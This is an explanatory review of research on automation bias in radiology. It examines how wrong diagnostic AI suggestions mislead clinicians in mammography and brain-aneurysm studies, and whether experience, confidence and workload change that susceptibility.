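# Who is most easily misled by wrong diagnostic AI: the roles of experience, confidence and workload

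## What it means to be misled by AI, and why some readers might be more at risk

Diagnostic AI is software that analyses a medical image, a test result or a patient's record and suggests a finding, for instance by marking a suspicious spot on a mammogram. Usually a clinician still makes the diagnosis and uses the software's output as advice. This advice can help a good deal. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. But these systems make mistakes, and some clinicians give up their own correct reading when the software is wrong, while others keep it. Researchers have tried to explain this difference by readers' experience,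 confidence and workload, where a reader is any clinician who interprets a medical image or test.

Suppose a radiologist reads a scan of the brain's arteries. Where a small branch leaves the main vessel, there is a funnel-shaped widening, a harmless variant called an infundibulum. The radiologist correctly records that there is certainly no aneurysm (a bulge in the vessel wall that can burst) there. Some weeks later, the same radiologist reads the same scan again, but this time AI software has marked the widening, and the radiologist records an aneurysm as likely.

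In a Munich study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read twenty scans twice, once with the AI software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The software falsely marked at least one spot on ten of the scans. On a four-point scale from "certainly not present" to "certainly present", the radiologists gave the falsely marked spots higher ratings when they could see the marks. Most of the increases were at spots they rated "certainly not present" without the software. The false marks moved their judgment in the wrong direction, though not every increase reversed a diagnosis, since a move from "certainly not" to "likely not" leaves it correct.

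### Two ways of going wrong

Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own correct judgment. The term came out of research on airline cockpits. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses the older definition, in which automated cues replace a careful search for information. Following a wrong suggestion, as the radiologist above did, is an error of commission. An error of omission happens when the software fails to flag a real problem and the reader, seeing no flag, misses it too.

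Errors of omission are harder to explain, because a reader can make them without trusting the software much. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) examines software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. Earlier studies had found that on average it helped or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased some readers' errors on others, and that it could harm the decisions even of readers who said they mistrusted it. They propose several explanations. Dismissing many false marks uses up attention that the rest of the image needs. A reader who has learned, correctly, that unmarked areas seldom contain cancer will search them less. A reader who counts on the software to catch missed cancers may start to demand stronger evidence before recalling a woman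 whose mammogram has no mark. None of these is complacency in the ordinary sense, so susceptibility, meaning how likely a reader is to give a worse answer because the advice was wrong, should be measured from readers' answers rather than inferred from how much they say they trust the software.

### Three measures that can disagree

One way to measure how much AI misleads readers is to compare their accuracy when the AI is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. This needs only their final answers, but the cases an AI gets wrong may also be hard for people, and some readers would have got them wrong without advice. Comparing readers who had advice with readers who didn't accounts for this. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, pooled four healthcare studies that made this comparison. Clinicians given wrong advice made the wrong decision 231 times out of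 427 (54%), and clinicians without advice did so 172 times out of 407 (42%). The pooled estimate was a 26% increase in the risk of a wrong decision.

Another measure counts overturned correct readings, also called accepted negative consultations. These are cases a reader got right unaided and then got wrong after wrong advice. Goddard regards this as the clearest measure of automation bias because it excludes readers who had the same wrong answer before seeing the advice. In four further studies that recorded answers before and after advice, overturned readings made up 6% to 11% of cases.

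Then there is reliance, which is how far the reader's final answer moves toward the AI's answer whether or not the AI is right. For yes-or-no decisions a common version is the switch fraction, as defined in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023):

switch fraction = decisions switched to agree with the AI ÷ decisions where the person and the AI first disagreed

For numerical estimates, researchers use a related measure, the weight of advice. Researchers exclude cases where the reader and the AI agree from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, these cases don't show whether the reader relied on the AI.

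These measures can rank the same two readers in opposite orders. In the table's ten invented yes-or-no cases, readers A and B start with identical unaided readings and see identical advice.

| Case | Unaided reading (A and B) | AI's answer | A's final answer | B's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | right (switched) | wrong |
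| 4 | wrong | right | right (switched) | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | right | right (switched) | wrong |
| 6 | wrong | right | right (switched) | wrong |
| 7 | right | wrong | wrong (switched) | wrong (switched) |
| 8 | right | wrong | right | wrong (switched) |
| 9 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Each reader disagrees with the AI in seven cases (3 to 9). Reader A switches to the AI's answer in five of them and reader B in two, so A relies on the AI far more. But A gives up only one of the three correct readings that the AI contradicts, while B gives up two. A ends with eight right answers and B with three.

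Wrong advice misled B more than A, but comparing their accuracy with right and wrong advice suggests the opposite. A gets all six cases right when the AI is right and two of four when it is wrong, a drop of 50 percentage points. B gets two of six and one of four, a drop of about 8 points. Most of the difference between these drops comes from A having made good use of the correct advice. Without the AI, both readers got three of the last four cases right. Wrong advice led A to get one of those three wrong and B to get two wrong. Case 10 counts against both readers in a tally of accuracy under wrong advice, although the advice changed nothing.

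The rate also depends on the denominator. B's two overturned readings are 20% of all ten cases but 67% of the three in which overturning was possible. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, divides by all AI-aided readings, and the 6% to 11% in Goddard's review is also a share of all cases. Such rates can look reassuringly small when the AI is seldom wrong, no matter how often readers follow its errors.

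Reader A is unusually good at telling right advice from wrong. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right in 75% of trials, participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. Based on the breakdown of those overrides, they rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, a small difference. More detailed advice and explanations changed how often participants followed the AI but did not make them better at spotting its errors. They still made more correct decisions, because the advice they followed was usually right.

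A group that relies less on AI may be resisting its mistakes, or it may be rejecting good and bad advice alike. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of how researchers measure reliance, separates over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). A single reliance score cannot show how often a reader makes each error.

### What it takes to show that a factor matters

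A moderator is a factor that makes an effect larger or smaller. If wrong advice harms trainees more than specialists, experience moderates the harm. Showing this requires a comparison between groups of readers, or between conditions such as hurried and unhurried reading; a large average effect is not enough. For example, Lyell and colleagues gave 120 medical students simulated prescribing tasks. Without decision support, the students withheld a particular safe drug in 7% of scenarios; when the software raised a false alarm about it, they withheld it in 64%. Interrupting the students, or giving them more complicated patients, did not significantly change the size of this effect. The experiment therefore shows that false alarms mislead people, but gives no sign that those two kinds of workload moderate the harm.

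More accurate readers are not necessarily less susceptible to wrong advice. Suppose specialists are right in 90% of cases unaided and 70% with wrong advice, while trainees fall from 70% to 50%. The specialists are more accurate in both conditions, but both groups lose 20 percentage points, so by that measure experience offers no protection. It offers a little if the loss is measured as a share of each group's correct unaided readings, because specialists lose 20 of every 90 (22%) and trainees lose 20 of every 70 (29%). Whether experience appears to protect readers therefore depends partly on how susceptibility is measured.

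A statistically significant drop among trainees and a non-significant one among specialists do not by themselves show that the groups differ, particularly when each group has only a few members. Researchers have to test the difference directly. They also cannot assign experience at random, as they can a countdown timer. Experienced readers differ from juniors in age, post and the kinds of cases they usually see, and any of these could explain a difference between the groups.

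### Why experience, confidence and workload might matter

Experience may protect readers because an expert can check the software against an independent answer. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of infundibula has good grounds to dismiss a software mark on one, while a first-year resident may have few. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton's theory of technology dominance (1998) predicts that people with little experience of a task will rely too heavily on decision aids. Rosbach and colleagues cite a supporting finding that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a decision aid contradicted it.

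There are also decent reasons to expect experienced readers to be misled more often. Experts are right more often, so they have more correct readings that wrong AI advice could overturn. Experience with the software may also have the opposite effect from experience with the task. Someone who has watched a system succeed for years has good grounds for checking it less, and Goddard cites a study in which familiarity with a system made people worse at monitoring it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on automation and found automation bias in both novices and experts. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

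Once a reader has an answer, confidence may affect how readily they give it up. Case confidence (how sure a reader is about a particular case) differs from self-rated skill (their general opinion of their own ability), so a reader can be sure of their skill but unsure about a scan. The usual expectation is that readers are more likely to accept advice when they doubt their own answer. Goddard reports that physicians accepted a decision aid's advice more often when they were less sure of their diagnosis, which fits an older model in which people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves.

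Confidence is a useful protection only if it goes along with being correct. A confident reader who is wrong will reject the advice that would have helped, and if the AI repeats the reader's mistake, the reader may never reconsider it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, connect this second pattern with confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. In the Munich aneurysm study, most of the increases in ratings came where radiologists had been certain. This is weaker evidence than it looks that certainty gives no protection, because about six in ten of the unaided ratings at the falsely marked spots were already at the bottom of the scale and could not go down.

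Workload includes the time available per case, the number of cases, competing tasks and fatigue. Checking advice takes time and attention, so a reader short of both is likely to check less. Romeo and Conti, drawing on earlier reviews, treat mental overload as one of the two most important causes of automation bias, and note that undue trust grows as the software's output becomes harder to verify. A joint statement by European and North American radiology societies, *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2019), warns that rapid reading makes radiologists prone to errors of omission in particular. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), people are least likely to catch a system's errors when they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift and the system has generally been reliable.

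But a hurried reader may instead ignore the software, because weighing a second opinion takes longer than keeping the first. Rosbach and colleagues note that some experiments on time pressure found more dependence on automation and others found less. Goddard cites a study in which people performed better on more difficult trials, apparently because they inspected the data more closely. Wrong advice can also add to the workload. In mammography, according to Alberdi and colleagues, readers have to examine and dismiss each false mark, which uses up some of the time they would need to check the advice.

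## The mammography experiment in which very experienced radiologists also lost accuracy

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in *Radiology* in 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, a team led from the University of Cologne, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. When its suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the right answer less than half the time. If experts resist wrong advice because they can check it against their own answer, radiologists with years of experience reading mammograms should have lost little accuracy.

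### Fifty mammograms and a pretend AI

The radiologists had to assign each mammogram a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), the scale that radiologists in the United States and some other countries use to report their findings. *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), an article for patients, lists the categories. Category 0 means that the radiologist needs more images before deciding. Category 1 means nothing abnormal, 2 a benign finding, 3 a probably benign finding that needs another look before the next annual mammogram, 4 a suspicious abnormality, and 5 a probable cancer. Category 6 is for cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed.

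Doctors use a mammogram's category, which is not itself a diagnosis, to decide what to do next. Changing the category from 3 to 4 can mean a biopsy instead of a repeat scan, but changing it from 1 to 2 makes little difference because neither category suggests cancer. Dratsch and colleagues measured how often readers chose the correct category, not the number of missed cancers or needless biopsies.

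Each radiologist first read ten mammograms for which the system always suggested the correct category. They then read 40 more, and the system suggested the wrong category for 12 of these. The interface could lay a heat map over the image to show the results of the system's supposed evaluation. The researchers had simulated the system rather than using a real AI product.

According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, 11 of the radiologists were inexperienced, with a mean of five months of reading mammograms. Another 11 were moderately experienced, with a mean of 13 months, and five were very experienced, with a mean of 129.6 months, or nearly 11 years. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives averages of 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years, which probably cover all of the radiologists' work and not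 just mammography. The article for patients lists zero to two months of mammography for the inexperienced group. Whichever figure is right for the beginners, the "moderately experienced" readers had only about a year of mammography experience, so the experiment mostly compares 22 people who were fairly new to mammography with five who had done it for about a decade.

### How far accuracy fell

With correct suggestions, the three groups did about equally well. With wrong ones, all three did much worse.

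| Group | Readers | Mean mammography experience | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Drop in percentage points | Drop as a share of accuracy with right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 | 75% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 | 69% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 | 45% |

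Of 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions, inexperienced readers got two or three right on average, moderately experienced readers three, and very experienced readers five or six. In the Radiological Society of North America's news report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch said the team had expected wrong suggestions to influence the less experienced readers in particular, and was surprised that they also affected the very experienced ones.

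The drop was statistically significant in every group, but that doesn't show that the groups differ from each other. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations puts average accuracy with wrong advice at about 10% to 29% for the inexperienced readers, 17% to 33% for the moderately experienced and 34% to 57% for the very experienced (95% ranges). So the very experienced group's lead is probably not just due to chance in who took part, even though the group had only five readers. The inexperienced and moderately experienced groups are too close to tell apart. The calculation doesn't account for the choice of the 12 mammograms, and a different 12 might have produced a larger or smaller lead.

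The same figures also limit how often each group can have followed the advice. When a suggestion was right, matching it meant answering correctly, so inexperienced readers matched right suggestions 79.7% of the time. They matched wrong suggestions at most 80.2% of the time, because they chose the correct category in the other 19.8% of cases. A beginner who accepted four in five suggestions, right or wrong, would have produced almost exactly these results. Some of the beginners' errors may have been wrong categories that the AI had not suggested, in which case they were a little better than that at telling good advice from bad. The very experienced readers matched 82.3% of the right suggestions and at most 54.5% of the wrong ones, a gap of at least 28 points. They were noticeably better at telling good advice from bad, but they still accepted many wrong suggestions.

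Dratsch and colleagues also scored how strongly readers leaned toward the system when it suggested too high a category. The mean score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. The inexperienced group differed significantly from both of the others, though its difference from the moderately experienced group was only just significant (p = 0.044). On this measure, a year of mammography seems to have made some difference. But the comparison covers only suggestions that made a mammogram look more worrying than it was, which can lead to needless tests. Readers may be better or worse at resisting suggestions that are too low, which can leave a cancer untreated.

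### Different mammograms and no unaided reading

The drops in the table don't directly measure harm. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions were different from the 38 with right ones. The researchers could have rotated the wrong suggestions, so that each mammogram carried a right suggestion for some readers and a wrong one for others, but the study's abstract describes no such rotation. The published design therefore doesn't support the claim in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a later review written for sonographers, that the images were identical when the suggestions were right and when they were wrong. The study also didn't compare the radiologists' performance with and without AI, which the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

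Sánchez credits the study with strong internal validity, partly because it compares each reader with himself or herself. That does rule out differences between people as an explanation for the drop within a group. It doesn't rule out differences between mammograms. Each group's drop is the sum of three things:

drop = help from right advice + difference in difficulty + harm from wrong advice

The experiment measured only how much more accurate readers were on mammograms with right suggestions than on the 12 with wrong ones. That gap is the sum of three amounts. The first is the help, or how much the right suggestions raised accuracy compared with reading the same mammograms unaided. The second is the difference in difficulty, or how much more accurate readers would have been unaided on the mammograms with right suggestions than on the other 12. The third is the harm, or how much the wrong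 suggestions lowered accuracy on those 12 compared with how readers would have done unaided. Only the harm is susceptibility, and the experiment did not measure it separately.

Harder cases are unlikely to account for the entire drop. For that to be true, very experienced radiologists would have to get only 45.5% of the 12 right without any advice, which would mean the wrong suggestions did them no net harm. A real AI tends to fail on images that are hard for people too, but here the researchers made up the errors and had no need to put them on difficult mammograms. If they chose the 12 at random from the 40, the average difficulty of the 12 would usually be within about 9 percentage points of that of the other 28, and nearly always within 17. This assumes that the share of readers who would get a mammogram right unaided varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 25 points. An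 unlucky draw would therefore explain only a minority of a 60-point drop, and probably less than half of a 37-point one, although a deliberate choice could have produced a bigger difference. The bias scores also point to the suggestions having influenced readers, because difficulty alone gives readers no reason to err toward the category that the system happened to suggest.

The help from correct suggestions is a bigger problem for comparing the groups. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists with five months of mammography experience scored within three points of specialists with a decade of it. They would hardly have done so unaided, so the correct suggestions probably raised their accuracy considerably. This makes their drop in accuracy with wrong suggestions look larger, even if those suggestions did them no extra harm, as with reader A in the earlier invented example.

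Nobody measured the readers' unaided accuracy, so it is therefore unclear how much experience protected them. If every group would have got 70% of the 12 mammograms right unaided, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points for the inexperienced readers, 45 for the moderately experienced and about 25 for the very experienced. If the unaided figures were instead 45%, 55% and 75%, the losses were about 25, 30 and 30 points, and experience gave no protection in percentage points. The very experienced would still have lost a smaller share of their correct readings, 39% compared with about 55% for the other groups. The second set of figures is no less plausible than the first, given how new the inexperienced and moderately experienced readers were to the task.

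A later experiment shows how misleading the missing baseline can be. In July 2026, *Radiology* published a pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, which used a commercial AI tool and its real errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with the tool. In the final test set of 60 cases, the AI missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

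On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the tool. On the AI's false alarms, their median specificity (the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared) was 21% unaided and 39% with the tool. Without the unaided readings, both 39% figures would have looked like harm from the AI, even though the readers did better on the false alarms with the tool than without it. The fixed order leaves some room for doubt, since everyone read unaided first, and the medians cover all ten readers, so they don't show whether experience made a difference. Still, the 32-point drop in sensitivity on the same images makes it harder to dismiss the Cologne result as a product of difficult cases.

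### Trust, frequent errors and nothing at stake

Sánchez notes that the ten opening cases served to establish the system's credibility. A radiologist who has seen the system get all ten right has some reason to defer to it on the eleventh. The experiment therefore measured how radiologists treat wrong advice from a system that has just done well. If the errors had begun with the first mammogram, the radiologists might have grown wary sooner and lost less accuracy.

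After that opening, the system was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, or 30%, which Sánchez points out is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. It is hard to know how this affects the result. Frequent errors give readers more chances to notice that the system is unreliable, so they might follow a system that is seldom wrong more readily. But a system that is seldom wrong also does less damage overall. If readers responded to each suggestion as they did in Cologne, a 30% error rate would leave very experienced radiologists with about 71% of all mammograms correct and inexperienced ones with about 62%. At a 5% error rate, they would get about 80% and 77% correct. Most of the gap between the two groups would disappear, although inexperienced radiologists would still be far more likely to go wrong when the system did.

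The readings also had no consequences for patients. Radiologists might check a suggestion more carefully when a real woman could need a biopsy, or less carefully at the end of a long list. An error from real software usually has some cause in the image, such as dense tissue that resembles a tumour, which may make it more convincing than a category a researcher changed by hand. For these reasons, Sánchez classes the finding as a "signal", the review's label for results from single studies or weaker designs, and does not treat the percentages as estimates for routine screening.

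### Beginners also thought little of their own skill

The inexperienced readers gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten, and their own skill at assigning BI-RADS categories a median of two. The system had been right on 38 of the 50 mammograms (76%). A rating out of ten isn't a percentage, but this one suggests that many of these readers had not noticed how often the system was wrong. They were also less confident in their own BI-RADS ratings than the moderately and very experienced readers were, which Dratsch and colleagues suggest may have made them more vulnerable to wrong suggestions.

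Low confidence may have made the beginners more likely to follow wrong suggestions, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of inexperience, because the beginners both knew less about mammograms and thought less of their own ability. Perhaps they could not see what was wrong with the suggestions, and their self-rating of two out of ten was accurate. In that case, making them more confident would not have helped. Or perhaps they often had the right category in mind and gave it up because they trusted the system more than themselves. Both explanations predict the same pattern across the three groups.

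To separate the effects of experience and confidence, researchers would need to compare readers who have the same experience but rate their own skill differently, or change readers' confidence without changing what they know. Groups of 11, 11 and five leave few people for such a comparison. A general rating of skill also doesn't measure how confident readers were in each case, so it can't show whether they gave up the answers they were least sure of.

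### What later studies found

Other authors have drawn different lessons from the Cologne experiment. *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* says that the radiologists' experience level "didn't matter". This is wrong, because the very experienced readers were right about twice as often as the others when the advice was wrong. Kim and colleagues, whose aneurysm study appeared two years later, cite the experiment as evidence that automation bias diminishes with experience. Five radiology societies cite it in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, to warn that even the most experienced readers are not immune. The last two interpretations are compatible, and the data support both, though it is uncertain how much protection experience gives.

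Beginners do not always follow AI as readily as the Cologne figures suggest. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents assigned categories on their own before they saw an AI system's output, then changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. Their sensitivity for categories 4 and above, judged against an expert consensus, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. Recording an answer first may make it easier to stand by. But the 9.7% isn't comparable with how often the Cologne beginners followed wrong suggestions, because it is a share of all readings, including those where the AI gave the resident no reason to change the category.

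The closest thing to a replication is a study by Filippo Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, published in *European Radiology* in 2026. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience, read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and finally with AI and heat maps, with at least a month between readings. Without telling the readers, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. Sometimes readers saw the suggestion before making their own decision, and sometimes only after recording a first reading.

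When readers saw the wrong suggestion first, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it after making their own reading, they revised a correct reading toward it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The Cologne experiment could not count such reversals. Both rates fell by about half in the round with heat maps, but by then the readers were seeing the same mammograms for the third time. The Cologne interface also had heat maps, and readers there still lost a lot of accuracy.

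As in Cologne, the less experienced readers followed wrong suggestions more often. When the suggestion came first, the low-experience readers followed it in 41.7% of readings (25 of 60) and the high-experience readers in 30.0% (18 of 60). When it came second, the rates were 38.3% (23 of 60) and 28.3% (17 of 60). Differences of six or seven readings could easily arise by chance, and because each group had two readers, one unusually trusting or sceptical radiologist could have produced either difference.

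## Brain aneurysm scans: specialists were not swayed by false alarms

In the Munich aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues, nine radiologists read the same twenty brain scans with and without AI, which provided the unaided baseline that the Cologne experiment lacked. The AI's false alarms made the residents much more suspicious of harmless spots, but the three most experienced readers rated those spots about the same as they had without the software.

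### The same scans, with and without the marks

The scans came from an outpatient practice that routinely uses mdbrain, a commercial program that marks suspected aneurysms on MR angiograms (MRI scans of the arteries). A neuroradiologist (a radiologist who specialises in the brain) picked ten scans on which mdbrain had made at least one false mark. On the other ten, it had marked real aneurysms and made no mistakes. The false marks were on five vessel loops, three infundibula and two small perforating arteries, all of which are normal anatomy. Something in the image had caused these errors, unlike the made-up errors in Cologne.

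The inexperienced readers were three residents with six to twelve months in neuroradiology. The moderately experienced readers were three board-certified radiologists with two to three years in the field, and the very experienced readers were three board-certified neuroradiologists with four, six and fourteen years. The researchers first showed the readers five scans with correct marks to build their trust in the software. They also told the readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images, so readers saw each false alarm before they could form their own opinion.

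Each reader had the AI for one half of the scans in the first session and for the other half in the second, on average 45 days later. The researchers compared ratings of the same spot, and the mark on it was always wrong, so neither help from right advice nor a difference in difficulty could affect the result, as both could in Cologne. Only the harm remains, along with some noise:

change in rating = effect of the false mark + ordinary variation between two readings

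Radiologists don't always rate a scan the same way twice, but there is no obvious reason why that variation would raise residents' ratings and not specialists'. Splitting the scans also controls for practice, because a reader who improves between sessions improves on scans both with and without AI. By contrast, Lehnen, Schievelkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of an AI software on the diagnostic performance and reading time*, had six readers use mdbrain first and read unaided at least six weeks later, so any improvement from practice would appear in the unaided readings.

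### More doubt among residents, and more follow-up scans

Each arrow in the table runs from the reading without AI to the reading with it. The second and third rows cover only the ten falsely marked spots, rated by three readers in each group.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiology experience | 6–12 months | 2–3 years | 4–14 years |
| Spots rated "certainly not present" | 63.3% → 23.3% | 60.0% → 46.7% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
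| Spots with follow-up recommended | 10 → 22 of 30 | 11 → 12 of 30 | 11 → 9 of 30 |
| Sensitivity (per aneurysm) | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
| Specificity (per patient) | 81% → 66% | 70% → 79% | 88% → 94% |
| Mean reading time per scan | 228 → 164 s | 157 → 126 s | 154 → 118 s |

Without the marks, the three groups were almost equally sure that these spots were harmless, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of each group's correct readings. With the marks, the residents' "certainly not present" ratings fell from 19 to seven and the moderately experienced readers' from 18 to 14, while the neuroradiologists' stayed at 19. The statistical test on the neuroradiologists' ratings gave p = 0.59, which is only possible if some ratings changed, so increases and decreases must have roughly cancelled out.

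Specificity is a better guide to wrong diagnoses than the certainty of the ratings, because a less certain rating can still be correct. Every aneurysm-free scan in the set carried a false mark. The residents' specificity fell by 15 percentage points, but a fall of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.20), and even with the false marks they cleared about two thirds of these patients. There is much stronger evidence that false marks made residents less certain than that they caused wrong diagnoses.

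The residents' doubt still led them to recommend follow-up for 22 of the 30 harmless spots with the AI, compared with ten without it, a significant increase (p = 0.005). All of the additional recommendations were for another MRI. The residents recommended digital subtraction angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of the arteries, once with the AI and once without it.

The AI also helped the residents a great deal, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. The set had 12 aneurysms, so the three residents together made about 11 more detections out of a possible 36. The other two groups had little room to improve. But the residents' gain was partly due to the choice of scans. The set had roughly as many false marks as aneurysms, so a reader who believed a mark had about an even chance of being right.

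In ordinary practice the chance would be much lower. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have an aneurysm and that the software has 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity. About 16% of all scans would then carry a false alarm, and only about one alarm in ten would be real. (They give one in nine, which is the ratio of true alarms to false ones.) If residents behaved as they did in the study, the AI would help them find about six more aneurysms per 1,000 patients but lead them to recommend about 65 more needless follow-ups. The residents might well become more sceptical after seeing how often the marks were wrong. *Worthwhile or Not?*, which tested a commercial aneurysm detector on routine hospital scans, points to a similar trade-off. It estimates that using the software as a second reader would send 4% to 5% of patients for follow-up imaging and identify an aneurysm that matters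 for treatment in fewer than 1%.

### Three people in each group

Kim and colleagues tested each group separately and found that ratings changed significantly among the residents (p = 0.002) but not among the moderately experienced readers (p = 0.18) or the neuroradiologists. They did not test whether the groups differed. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains that two runs of the same experiment can easily produce p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, because the estimates behind them are only about 1.1 standard errors apart.

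By the same rough calculation, the residents differed from the moderately experienced readers by about 1.2 standard errors, which is well within chance. The gap between the residents and the neuroradiologists was between 1.8 and 2.6 standard errors, depending on the direction of the neuroradiologists' small changes. That is suggestive, but the calculation treats the 30 ratings in each group as independent, when they came from three people looking at ten spots. One unusually trusting resident could have produced much of the result. Kim and colleagues calculated in advance how many readings they needed to compare results with and without AI across all readers, not to compare the groups.

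It is also unclear what kind of experience protected the neuroradiologists. They had done three to ten years of interventional work, in which doctors treat vessels from the inside with catheters. The moderately experienced readers had done one or two years of this, and the residents none. Knowing the brain's arteries well may matter more than years of reading scans.

Another aneurysm study gives some support to the idea that readers learn to dismiss false marks fairly early. Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, had two radiologists in Lausanne read 100 scans with and without a detector that averaged 1.62 false marks per scan. On the 63 scans without aneurysms, the junior radiologist, who had two years of neuroimaging experience, reported an aneurysm on 18 unaided and 20 with the AI. The senior,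 with 13 years, went from none to one. The AI slowed both readers by about 15 seconds per scan, which Di Noto and colleagues attribute partly to the time spent on false marks. However, both readers may have learned to ignore the software because it made so many false marks, whatever their experience.

A similar problem may have affected the Munich result. In a preprint, Kim and colleagues warned that the unusual number of false alarms might have gradually reduced readers' trust and led the study to understate the bias. The published paper omits this warning. If the neuroradiologists noticed the false alarms sooner than the residents did, some of their resistance may have come from learning that this set of marks was unreliable.

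False alarms were much rarer in the study by Lehnen and colleagues, where mdbrain made 25 false marks on 186 scans. The readers, who ranged from medical students to a neuroradiologist, reported fewer false aneurysms with the software than without it (0.06 per scan compared with 0.09). Lehnen and colleagues suggest that readers dismissed doubtful spots more readily when the software had not marked them. For example, the neuroradiologist mistook an infundibulum for an aneurysm when working unaided, but not when the software had left it unmarked. An average over ordinary scans can therefore improve even if false marks mislead readers on the few scans that have them.

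### Aneurysms that the software misses

The Munich researchers tested false alarms only, so their results don't show whether neuroradiologists would catch an aneurysm the AI had missed. Many of the readers assumed that a commercial product must be tuned for high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss. But in the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the same software marked only 37 of 54 aneurysms (68.5%).

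All three groups also read faster with the AI, by 19% to 28%. If they saved some of that time by searching unmarked vessels less carefully, their accuracy on this set of scans would hardly have suffered. Several readers said that the software encourages complacency.

Experience gave less protection against misses in the Nottingham mammography study. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested specialist readers with a median of 14 years' experience. These readers did no worse on the AI's false alarms than they had unaided, but they caught far fewer of the cancers it missed. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated slightly less often when reading those cancers with the AI (0.44 times per second instead of 0.47). The radiologist Paola Clauser notes the same contrast in an editorial quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.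 She warns that experienced readers used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

The contrast may arise because a false mark sends the reader to a particular spot, where someone who knows the anatomy can recognise a vessel loop. When the AI misses an aneurysm, there is no mark to check, so a specialist's knowledge helps only if they search the rest of the scan anyway.

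### Following up a mark for legal reasons

Most of the increases began at "certainly not present". Some readers who moved away from that rating may have changed their minds about the anatomy, but others may have hesitated to write those words next to a mark. Two of the Munich radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding because of possible legal consequences, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. According to Kim and colleagues, some of the more experienced readers made such comments.

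A radiologist can order a scan because of the AI's mark without believing the AI at all. Suppose that missing an aneurysm is 50 times as bad as ordering a needless scan. Ordering the scan then makes sense when the chance of an aneurysm is above 2%. If overruling a correct mark would make the miss twice as bad for the radiologist, because a lawyer could point to the mark, the threshold falls to 1%. A radiologist who puts the chance at 1.5% would then order the scan only because of the mark, even though their opinion of the spot is the same.

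Greater skill helps to some extent, since a specialist may be sure enough to put the chance of an aneurysm well below either threshold. But some of the effort of disagreeing with the AI remains however unlikely an aneurysm is. One Munich reader noted that a reported AI finding unsettles referring doctors, and that radiologists then have to justify a different opinion. A follow-up scan may be easier, even when the radiologist is certain and correct.

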